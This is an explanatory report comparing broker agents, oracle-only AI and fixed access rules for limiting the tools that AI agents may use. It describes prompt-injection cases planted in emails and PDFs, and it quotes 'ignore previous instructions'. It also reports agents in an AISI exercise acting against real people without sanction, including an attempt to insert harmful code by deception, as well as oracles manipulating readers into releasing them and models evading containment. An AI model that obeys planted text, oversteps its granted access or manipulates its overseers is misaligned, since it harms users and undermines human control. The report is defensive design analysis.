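# Broker agents that decide which tools other AI agents may use, compared with question-answering systems and fixed rules

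## Agents, tools and permissions

A broker, or gatekeeper, is the part of an AI system that decides which tools, data and credentials another AI system may use for a given task. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have worked for half a century on keeping programs away from files they don't need. The problem has returned because AI systems now send messages, move money and change files as well as answer questions. Developers concerned about this have two simpler alternatives to a broker. They can build a system that only answers questions and leaves the acting to people, or they can write access rules before knowing what the tasks will be and apply the same rules to every task.

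### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces only text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, which are functions that fetch information (read an email) or change something (make a bank transfer). An ordinary program called the harness runs the model and the tools in a loop, which Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe roughly as follows. The harness gives the model the user's request and a record of every tool call so far, with the results. The model either proposes the next call or declares the task finished. If it proposes a call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and repeats the loop. Because the model picks each step after seeing the last result, instead of following a sequence programmed in advance, agents are useful for open-ended errands but hard to predict.

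The user's request and the text that tools return sit in the same record, so the model reads its instructions alongside text such as a stranger's email, which causes a good deal of trouble. However, the model can only propose an action, such as a bank transfer, and separate software carries it out. Permission systems check the proposal before that happens. Plain deterministic code, called an enforcer, should do this check by comparing each proposed call with the agent's permissions and blocking any call they don't allow.

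Suppose an assistant can read the user's inbox, list bank transactions, send email and send money. If the user types "refund the person who sent me money last week", the assistant lists the transactions, finds the payment and sends the money back. If the user instead types "summarise my inbox" and the assistant sends money during that task, it is theft, even if the call is identical. Tiffany and colleagues use this pair of requests to show that nobody can tell whether a call is legitimate from the call alone, because that depends on what the user asked for.

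### Permission, ability and least privilege

The word "capability" causes confusion here because computer security and AI research use it differently. In computer security it means a permission. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to use the object named on it. In AI research, a model's capabilities are what it is skilled enough to do, such as write working code or find a security flaw. From here on, "capability" means a permission to use a tool, a data source or a credential, whether or not the software represents it as a ticket, and "ability" means a model's skill.

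Removing a tool from an agent does not make the agent less skilled. An assistant without the send-money tool still has everything the model learned in training about bank transfers, and if it can send email, it might persuade someone else to make one. A short list of permissions therefore limits what an agent can do directly, but the more able the agent, the less safe it is to assume that the list also limits what it can bring about.

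By the standard principle of least privilege, also from Saltzer and Schroeder, the list should be as short as the job allows. Every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in the wording reproduced by *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a web page about their work. The same page gives a companion principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. An enforcer that an agent can sometimes bypass does not meet this requirement.

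Least privilege is widely accepted but hard to apply to agents, because what is "necessary to complete the job" changes with every request. A programmer who writes a payroll program knows what payroll needs, but someone who sets up a general assistant doesn't know whether the next request will be for a refund or a summary. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, conclude that the smallest set of privileges an agent needs is "dynamic". A person or a program has to work it out from a request in ordinary language. The result can be an over-grant, which gives the agent a capability the task does not need, or an under-grant, which withholds one that it does.

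In practice, organisations mostly err by granting too much access. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the work grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds, the team grants more write access than it intended and never revisits the decision. Microsoft also warns about permissions that look harmless individually. For example, the four-tool assistant can read the inbox, which exposes nothing to outsiders, and send email, which also seems harmless, but with both permissions it can forward the entire inbox to a stranger.

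### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Giving an agent more permissions than it needs would matter less if agents reliably did what their users asked. The best-known reason they don't is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, to redirect its actions. For example, an email might tell any AI assistant to send £400 to a certain account. The model receives that text in the same input as the user's request and may act on it. Developers train models to resist such attacks and add filters, but Tiffany and colleagues judge that even the best safeguards remain vulnerable.

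An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that failed to find what it was looking for, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent the owner unsolicited emails. A permission check works whatever the cause. It blocks a transfer that an agent proposes while summarizing an inbox, whether the agent followed a planted instruction or misread something.

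Security engineers call the underlying weakness the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so staff had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

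The compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from the staff, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given write. This made it a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory also held other sensitive files. It could refuse to write anywhere in the directory, but some customers might have a proper reason to write there. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, in the sense of tickets that each identify a file and authorise writing to it. The compiler gets one ticket for the statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the debugging output. A customer with no ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

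The assistant with standing permission to send money is in much the same position as the compiler, because its authority comes from the user but the account number may come from an email. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which even a sensible-looking permission fails. A user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and file one report in a named software repository. Hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, which belongs to the attacker. The agent is allowed to file reports, and the user asked for one, so a check against a list of permitted tools would allow the call. The agent could also file the report in the wrong repository by accident if it mistook a table heading for the repository's name.

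Hardy's remedy carries over to agents only partly. A programmer can specify in a compiler's source code which ticket goes with which write. A language model has no equivalent fixed place for this because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, text from every source enters one planning process on an equal footing. Narrow tickets still help, because they leave little to redirect. A thief could do a lot with a capability to "send money", but almost nothing with a capability to send £40 to the person who paid £40 last week. However, somebody first has to find out the name and the sum, which on Monday morning were in the bank's records and not in the user's request.

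### Three designs

An oracle-only design gives the AI system no tools that change anything in the world. The system can summarise the inbox, but if the user asks for the refund, it only reports who paid and how much, and the user makes the transfer. A planted instruction therefore cannot make the system move money. The instruction can still corrupt the answer, and a user who trusts a wrong account number will pay the wrong person.

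Fixed rules let the assistant act within limits that someone set before either request was made. A rule that permits sending money leaves the assistant open to theft while it summarises the inbox, and a rule that forbids it prevents the refund. A cap of £50 per transfer limits the loss, but it applies to both requests, so a thief can transfer as much as the user can.

A broker reads the user's request and decides which tools the assistant may use. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", it lets the assistant list transactions and send money. For "summarise my inbox", it grants access only to the inbox. If a line planted in an email then fools the assistant into proposing a transfer, the enforcer blocks the call because the broker didn't grant that tool. The drawback is that the broker, often itself a language model, can also make mistakes, and the permissions depend on how it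 interprets the request.

### When permissions are fixed

The designs that let agents act differ mainly in whether someone sets the permissions before any task, at the start of a task, or while the task runs.

Someone who writes a fixed rule before any task knows only what the system is for. That is enough for most software. Tiffany and colleagues observe that operating systems have long confined programs this way, because developers know a program's purpose when they build it. The purpose of a general assistant is to do what the user asks, which is too broad to yield a useful limit.

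A per-task grant is a set of capabilities chosen from the task's description and fixed before work begins. The assistant has not yet opened any email at that point, so whoever or whatever draws up the grant can work from the request and the tools' documentation alone, out of an attacker's reach. The grant protects the inbox summary very well but the refund much less, because on Monday the assistant legitimately holds the send-money tool. Tiffany and colleagues note that if the grant covers the whole tool, it permits sending any amount to any account.

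Facts that were missing at the start become available while the task runs. Once the assistant has listed the transactions, for example, its permission to send money can be narrowed to one person and one sum. A grant that can be narrowed or widened during the task is a revisable grant. However, any later decision comes after the agent has read material that an attacker may have written. A message in that material cannot change a grant fixed at the start, but it might influence the broker to widen a revisable one, which is dangerous. As a compromise, a rule fixed at the start can refer to facts that emerge later ("only to someone on last week's list of payers").

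The word "static" has two meanings in the research papers. Tiffany and colleagues use it only for rules written before any task is known, while elsewhere it also covers a policy written for a single task and then left unchanged. This report uses only the first meaning, because the two kinds of rule give different results for Monday's refund and Tuesday's summary.

### Ten runs out of 122

Agents with broad permissions can take actions nobody sanctioned, as happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks that the institute set seven models and ran 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a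 single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deception, but a human reviewer stopped it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools for the exercise, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the sealed environment that separated them from the institute's other systems. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, meaning that the agents' access was wider than the authority anyone meant to give them. Bhushan contrasts it with containment failures, such as OpenAI's incident earlier that summer, in which models defeated the controls around them. The distinction is useful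 for judging brokers because narrower grants address the AISI case but do little against an agent that can get past the enforcer.

By subtraction, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned action, about one in five, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused. Some runs also had a faulty task description that implied no permitted solution existed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

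Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Clearer instructions would probably help, but there is reason not to rely on them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated re-runs, the model often carried on even where its answer to a separate question was that doing so would harm real people. In October, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) records that by then the institute had paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its evaluations.

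A limit has to be built into the software as well as written down. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its model Claude was told during an evaluation that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

The agents in the AISI case needed to download tools, and they could have had good reasons to get one from GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. Part of the activity also took place on GitHub, so limiting the agents to a list of approved websites might not have been enough. A grant that allowed downloads from GitHub but refused posting to it would have come closer to what the exercise required.

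## AI systems that only answer questions

An AI system that cannot post on GitHub needs no rule against posting there. The oracle-only design takes this idea to its limit. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were concerned that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more able than any human, might steer the future according to flawed goals. They warn that even an Oracle AI is hard to control.

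LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki page on a forum where people discuss AI risk, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle AI". The word "oracle" also covers much more limited software. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, distinguish the superintelligent question-answerer from the "domain-specific oracle", a component that a larger system queries about one subject, such as a computer algebra program that works out integrals. Arbital's *Oracle* notes that writers often assume an oracle is also "boxed", meaning sealed off except for a channel that carries questions in and answers out. Boxing is a separate protection that has to hold against a system that tries to get out, whereas the oracle-only design is a decision about what to connect to the system.

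### Why a read-only agent is different

A read-only agent has no tools for changing things either, but it chooses what to look up. If a user asks for a summary of an inbox, in a strict oracle-only design a person or an ordinary program collects the emails and gives them to the model with the question, and the model returns a summary. A read-only agent might instead open one email, search the web for the sender, and then open a result.

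Those choices have effects outside the system. A web search for a payer's name gives that name to the search company. An agent can also copy a paragraph of private email into the web address it requests, where the site's owner can read it. A line planted in one document can change what the agent looks up next, which could not happen if someone had chosen the material beforehand. By this test, a chatbot with web search is a read-only agent, although most people would call it a system that answers questions.

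### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

An AI system without tools can influence the world only through its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assume the worst about such a system, which they call an oracle. They model it as a program of unlimited intelligence that picks whichever output brings the most reward. They also assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that release would bring the highest reward. An oracle without added safeguards would then give that answer to any question. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer would remove its incentive to seek release, but also any incentive to answer correctly.

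Their "counterfactual oracle" gets round this with a random draw:

1. A user asks for a number that later events will settle, such as a company's profit, and the oracle commits to an answer.
2. In most rounds, the software shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards does the user see the answer.
3. In a few random rounds, the software hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic checker waits for the true figure, scores the answer against it and pays out the reward.

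The oracle gets no reward for manipulating a reader, because its reward is zero in every round in which someone reads the answer. It is rewarded for accuracy in the other rounds if the checker uses a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected outcome. A common one is −(F − o)², where F is the true figure and o is the oracle's answer. Its expected value is −Var(F) − (E[F] − o)². When nobody reads the answer, the oracle cannot affect the variance, Var(F), so it maximizes its expected reward by answering E[F], the average outcome it expects, which makes the second term zero. That average is for a world in which nobody saw the prediction, hence the term "counterfactual".

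Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network's error fell to zero in the erased rounds but not in the rounds where investors saw the prediction, which is a drawback of the design. When investors see a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company on course to earn 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. An accurate published forecast for that company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for public accuracy would have an incentive to publish 10.5, which would raise the profit to that level. The counterfactual oracle has no such incentive, but its readers have to allow for their own reaction to the forecast.

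The design also suits only some questions. An oracle can usefully answer "Will this treatment work?" only if someone tries the treatment in the erased rounds, so that the checker has a result to score. The user also may not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read an oracle's answer.

### Choosing from a fixed list

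Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", keeps the incentive to manipulate but removes the means. The developers write a list of answers they are confident are safe, and the oracle can only pick one answer from it. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

A bit is one yes-or-no digit, and k bits can distinguish 2^k messages, so picking one answer from a list of N can carry at most log₂ N bits. That is 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer, about 4.7 bits for a choice among 26 companies and 10 bits for a choice among 1,024 answers. Doubling the list adds only one bit. A choice among 26 companies leaves little room for persuasion compared with an email of 1,000 characters, which takes up 8,000 bits at the usual eight bits per character.

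The refund from the earlier example would suit such an oracle. If eight people paid the user last week, ordinary code could list their names and the oracle could pick one, which takes three bits. An instruction planted in an email could still make the oracle pick the wrong payer, but it could not get a stranger's account number into the answer.

However, an answer of only a few bits can still matter a great deal. For example, "Is it safe to connect you to the internet?" takes a one-bit answer. Even if developers limit the length of answers, they still have to judge whether an answer is safe as a reply to a particular question.

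The total also grows with every question. Suppose the developers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for half of the answer and another for the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that each could supply half of a dangerous message, since two answers together allow 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages. Splitting the question is safe only if the developers can check and reward one half before they ask for the other. For the same reason, the oracle's reward must depend on its next answer alone. Otherwise it could gain by spreading a harmful message over a series of innocent-looking replies.

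People always read a low-bandwidth answer, so it can bring about what it predicts. If an oracle names the stock that will do best this week, investors may bid up that stock's price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives one. However, the design can handle questions whose answers a program could not score. To find the most promising research project on a list, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better, in the funder's opinion, its choice turned out.

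Safety of this kind can make a system much less useful. Arbital gives the example of an oracle that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. People might well be able to build it safely, but Arbital's writers cannot see how to use it "to save the world".

### From boxed agents to predictors

The constrained oracles start with a system that already pursues reward and remove what it could gain by manipulation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a system that pursues nothing, called Scientist AI, and notes its similarity to earlier oracles. Its world model generates theories to explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. Given a question and a possible answer, its inference machine uses the weighted theories to return the probability that the answer is right. The inference machine keeps no memory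 between questions.

This approach is based on dividing agency into intelligence, goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and "affordances", the actions open to a system. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one should prevent most such escapes. Permission systems limit only affordances. Scientist AI limits them to calculating probabilities and, if the design works, also has no goals, so one protection remains if the other fails.

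A chatbot without tools can take few actions, but it may still have goals. Its developers first train it to imitate writing by humans, who have goals, and then to give answers that human raters approve of. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that both steps can produce goals nobody specified. Their example from existing models is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They want a "disinterested" predictor instead, one with no stake in the effects of its predictions.

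Two features of the training serve this end. First, the developers label almost every statement in the data as a claim somebody made, except for direct measurements, computed results and proofs. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the predictor has to estimate how probable the claim is. Second, under "consequence-invariance", training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed body of data and is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from that data and a set of starting assumptions. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the model based on what happened after each was deployed.

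### The safety argument, premise by premise

Perfect training would give exactly those probabilities. Real training produces imperfect predictors, which are the subject of the 2026 safety argument. In that argument, each predictor has a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by a set amount. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of that harm above an overall limit even with the guardrail.

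One premise is that the relevant kind of harm requires many coordinated errors. To help an AI system escape human oversight, for instance, a predictor would have to rate a long series of harmful answers as safe, in a way that fits together. This premise seems reasonable for elaborate plots, but the argument does not cover harm from a single mistake, such as one wrong account number in the refund case.

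The argument also depends on dangerous predictors being rare among predictors of similar accuracy. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has 100 users and 100 safety-critical exchanges with each. To harm them all, the predictor must err in the dangerous direction 10,000 times. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They give this number only for a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. A neural network's errors are often related, and one blind spot can produce the same mistake in thousands of conversations. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be one in 100. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie along directions in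 which predictors vary freely with little loss of accuracy.

The remaining premise is that training does not favour the dangerous predictors. Consequence-invariance supports this, because training gets no signal about which predictors would cause harm. Training could still favour dangerous ones by accident, if they shared some feature that it selects for.

The paper combines the last two premises to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. That probability is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is that the bound holds at every level of accuracy, so it also holds for the average over all levels.

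The argument therefore depends on how large C and R are, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors of similar accuracy, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. The theorem also depends on what the data reveal, so an honest predictor can miss a hazard for which it has little evidence. The labelling process has no finished algorithm, only a set of requirements. The paper usefully explains what would have to be true for such a predictor to be safe, which supports building and testing one, but it does not provide test results.

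### Limits on the predictor's tools

A predictor that could never look anything up would be of little use for current questions. The 2026 paper allows look-ups through tool calls under strict conditions. Each call must be meant to make the current answer more accurate, and the predictor may use the result only as evidence. New documents must be labeled in the same way as the training data before the predictor reads them. If a learned component chooses the tool calls, its developers must define success as better prediction, never as an effect on the world.

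The "scaffold", ordinary code around the predictor that people can inspect, does the searching. This keeps the predictor close to a strict oracle even when the whole system behaves like a read-only agent. Training the predictor by trial and error on the results of its own actions would violate the conditions of the safety argument. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full agent with tools to later work.

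### Answers that manipulate their readers

The oldest objection to oracles is that they could persuade their readers to do what they can't do themselves. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in a passage that Sarma and Hay reproduce, imagine an oracle that guesses each person's weaknesses and finds the arguments that will persuade them to give it power. They add that altruistic people are vulnerable too, because the oracle can offer an end to poverty or disease. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-plays in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into releasing it. The oracle players succeeded surprisingly often, although games between people are weak evidence about AI.

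The constrained designs are the best replies to the worry that an oracle might persuade people. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing by persuasion, provided nobody can tamper with its checker, and the low-bandwidth oracle can output too little to persuade anyone of much. Sarma and Hay list the simpler measure of resetting the oracle after every question, so that it cannot gradually influence someone over many conversations. The disinterested predictor has no incentive to persuade anyone, if the argument for it holds.

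These replies deal with a system that has a motive. Prompt injection can corrupt an oracle's answers even when the oracle has no motive, and the 2026 safety argument does not cover prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues expect their labels to help, because the predictor would receive "ignore previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, but they have not tested this.

Even true answers can be dangerous. *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay critical of oracles, warns that people might use powers that no human could have invented. It also questions whether an oracle would weigh the consequences of answering as its users would, so that it could warn them. This is awkward for defenders of oracles, because a system that gave such warnings would need to understand and apply human values, and the oracle was meant to avoid relying on that.

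In *Re: Passive AI*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom defends the oracle by arguing that the alternative is worse. A wise user could ask the oracle how to make later steps safer, and an unwise one would presumably have built an AI that acts on the world directly instead. The guardrail in the 2026 design is a more technical reply, because it estimates the harm that releasing an answer would do. But people still have to specify which harms count, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question and do not try to settle.

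### Plans that people carry out

A user can ask an oracle what to do next to reach a goal, do it, report the result and ask again. The oracle has no tools, but together they work much like the agent loop, with the user in place of the harness. A short program could replace the user. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe this as a way to turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, and add that feeding the results back in could make it aware of its own situation.

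In reply, they propose that Scientist AI check its own questions and answers and withhold any answer whose estimated probability of harm is too high. They say the checker must be at least as able as the system it checks, and that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. The check could stop a request for a weapon design, but it seems less likely to stop a long plan made up of harmless-looking steps. The 2026 paper acknowledges that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large effect.

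Despite this objection, the oracle-only design still offers some protection, because a person who carries out a plan can refuse a step, notice that an account number looks wrong or ask someone else. How much protection this gives depends on whether the person understands the plan and has time to think about it. Someone who pastes in fifty commands without reading them provides very little. If a program runs the commands, the design is no longer oracle-only in any useful sense.

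### Competition from systems that act

A safe oracle will not help much if nobody uses it. An agent can run an experiment, see the result and try something else, while an oracle has to wait for a person at every step. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI. They see global coordination as the only way out of this race, and hope that countries would be more willing to agree if a safer kind of AI offered many of the same benefits. Their main example is scientific research, where a system that only predicts can still propose hypotheses and help scientists choose experiments.

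In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead separate the part that acts from the part that must stay honest. The scaffold or a human team can search databases and run simulations, while the predictor only estimates probabilities. It can also be used to estimate the risk of actions that other agents propose. This separation might recover much of what an agent can do, though they do not measure how much slower or less effective the combination would be.

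It also allows the system as a whole to do more than answer questions. Once the scaffold can run code and call outside services, the predictor's honesty does not determine how the scaffold may use those abilities. The paper requires the scaffold's choices to follow explicit criteria that people can audit, but does not specify which tools the scaffold should have for a given task.

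## Rules fixed in advance

The simplest way to decide which tools an AI system can use is to write static rules before anyone gives it a task. These rules can limit which tools an agent calls, what its role covers, which values it puts into a call, or which permissions it holds at the same time. Most real systems combine these kinds of limits.

### Tool allowlists

An allowlist names the tools an agent may call, and the enforcer blocks the rest. The inbox-and-refund assistant needs the send-money tool to issue the refund, but allowing that tool also makes it available during the inbox summary, when it could be used to steal money.

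The list only works reliably if software enforces it. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested models that could see tools they had no permission to use. The models called those tools in 48–68% of adversarial scenarios, despite instructions not to. Putting an explicit list of permitted tools in the prompt reduced the rate to 4–37%, depending on the model. Uppala then added a program that removes forbidden tools from those the model is shown, which makes the rate zero by design.

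### Role ceilings

A role ceiling permits everything a job might need. *Skilder*, the system in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), gives an agent a catalogue of company roles. The agent learns the role its task seems to require, and a router blocks any call outside it. An agent that has learned only "Tier 1 Support" therefore cannot use an administrator's tool, even if the user insists. It can learn a second role if the conversation changes subject, so its access is ultimately limited by the full set of roles open to it.

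A role can also belong to the person giving the instructions. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway, a separate server that checks each tool call before it runs. The gateway uses a cryptographic signature to verify who sent the latest message, then looks up whether that person is an owner, a member or a guest. A guest therefore gets no extra permissions by typing "the owner approved this".

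This does little to protect the inbox summary. The user owns the account and may send money from it, and the planted email reaches the assistant while it is working for that user. Kodathala acknowledges that only limits on arguments and on the rate of calls constrain such an attack. A "personal assistant" role has the same weakness because it would have to allow both email and payments.

### Argument limits

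Arguments are the values an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as a recipient and an amount. An argument limit can allow payments only to approved payees, whereas an allowlist alone leaves the choice of recipient to the model, as *ToolFence* (2026) points out. The aiAuthZ gateway can also restrict file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the size of anything the agent writes.

An approved-payee list would stop a transfer to a thief's account, but it would also stop the refund if last week's payer was not on the list. It would not stop the assistant from paying the wrong person on the list.

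A rule can do better by referring to records instead of a list. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) includes such a rule for a simulated shop. It allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's profile. The developers write the rule once, and the permitted destinations depend on the order and the customer's profile.

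A similar rule for the assistant might allow transfers only to accounts that have paid the user, up to the total each has paid. That would permit the refund and block transfers to a stranger's account. However, a planted email could still make the assistant refund someone who was owed nothing.

### Prohibited combinations

Static rules can also forbid combinations of permissions that look harmless individually. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of reading sensitive data and then sending something over the network.

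The best-known rule of this kind is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access private data and communicate externally should have a human's approval or some other reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developer can guard against this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or letting it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

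The inbox summary satisfies the rule if the assistant cannot send anything. The refund is harder because the assistant may read text written by strangers, the bank records are private, and a transfer changes something. A strict developer would require the user to approve the transfer. Meta warns that users may approve such requests without checking them, and that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

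Palumbo and colleagues built a system called FORGE that enforces a narrower version. They write the rule in Datalog, a logic language first used for querying databases:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The enforcer blocks an action if it sends something outside, carries sensitive data and may have been influenced by untrusted text. FORGE records which messages and tool results fed into each later step and passes their labels on to that step. If the assistant reads a stranger's email, writes a note about it and then drafts a message from the note, the message is still labelled as tainted.

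In a small test of this rule, Palumbo and colleagues planted instructions in a document that an agent had to summarise. An agent with only a warning in its prompt sent top-secret data to the attacker in all five trials. With the rule in force, none of the five attacks succeeded. The agent also completed a harmless task every time, but that task was to email an internal report to an internal recipient, which the rule allowed.

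### Preset modes

Developers often package static rules as modes that a user can select. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, offer four:

- Read-only mode permits inspection but no changes.
- Workspace-write mode permits controlled edits within a project, and asks before broad commands or network access.
- Full-access mode permits ordinary actions but keeps checks on high-risk ones.
- Plan mode permits planning and safe inspection, without writing anything.

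A read-only mode gives an assistant enough access to summarize an inbox but not to issue a refund. A user who wants it to do both has to switch modes between tasks or leave it in a mode with broader permissions.

The order of the checks also matters. Agentao first denies actions that its developers consider unsafe in any mode, then applies the read-only restriction, any denials specific to the run, the host application's rules and finally the mode's own rules. If nothing matches, the call goes ahead unless its tool requires confirmation. The aiAuthZ gateway instead refuses any tool its policy does not mention. That seems safer, because developers will sometimes add a tool and forget to write a rule for it.

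### Review, consistency and separation

People can review and test static rules before an agent does any work. If the rules are written in Datalog, for example, developers can search for contradictions and redundant rules, or ask under what conditions the enforcer would block a payment.

Static rules also give the same verdict whenever the facts they check are the same. FORGE's rule on tainted data checks whether the agent has read untrusted text, but a rule that checks only the caller and the action gives the same verdict whatever the agent has read. Kodathala tested models on logs of about 500 to 48,000 tokens (word fragments) that contained a hidden instruction to leak data. Some models refused the instruction in the short log but followed it in longer ones. The gateway, whose rules ignore the surrounding text, blocked all 12 attempts. Its decisions took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while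 calls to the models took seconds.

Rules that a model writes anew each time are less consistent than rules fixed in advance. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness setting at zero. The average similarity between versions was only about 0.76, and 0.60 when they compared meaning alone.

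The remaining advantage of fixed rules is that text the agent reads cannot change them. The aiAuthZ gateway keeps its policy on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, so even a fully deceived agent cannot edit it. But the gateway works only if the agent has no other route to its tools. When Kodathala connected the gateway to two agent programs and left their built-in shell, file and web tools on, the model used those tools and never consulted the gateway.

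### Guarantees in narrow domains

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how many of the rules that organisations care about can be enforced by "symbolic guardrails", their term for checks that ordinary program code carries out by logic, without a model's judgment. They took the written policies for an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and removed sentences that were not usable requirements. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements that remained (74%).

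Most of the checks were simple. For instance, the code confirms that a ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it. Only five of the 93 needed more elaborate methods, such as tracking how information flows or enforcing the order of actions.

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the checks. All the agents had the full policy in their prompts. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the ordinary tasks were:

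| Agent | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users deliberately tried to make the medical agent break a rule, violations without checks rose to 62%. With the checks on, violations were zero everywhere, but this follows from the design, because the study counted exactly the violations that the code blocks. The utility result is more informative. Agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks on, although many developers expect guardrails to make agents less useful. The gains were statistically significant for the in-car and medical agents but not for the airline agent.

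Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking a call helps because the error message explains the problem, so the agent can try something else. FORGE gave a similar result in another customer-service test, where average task success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop.

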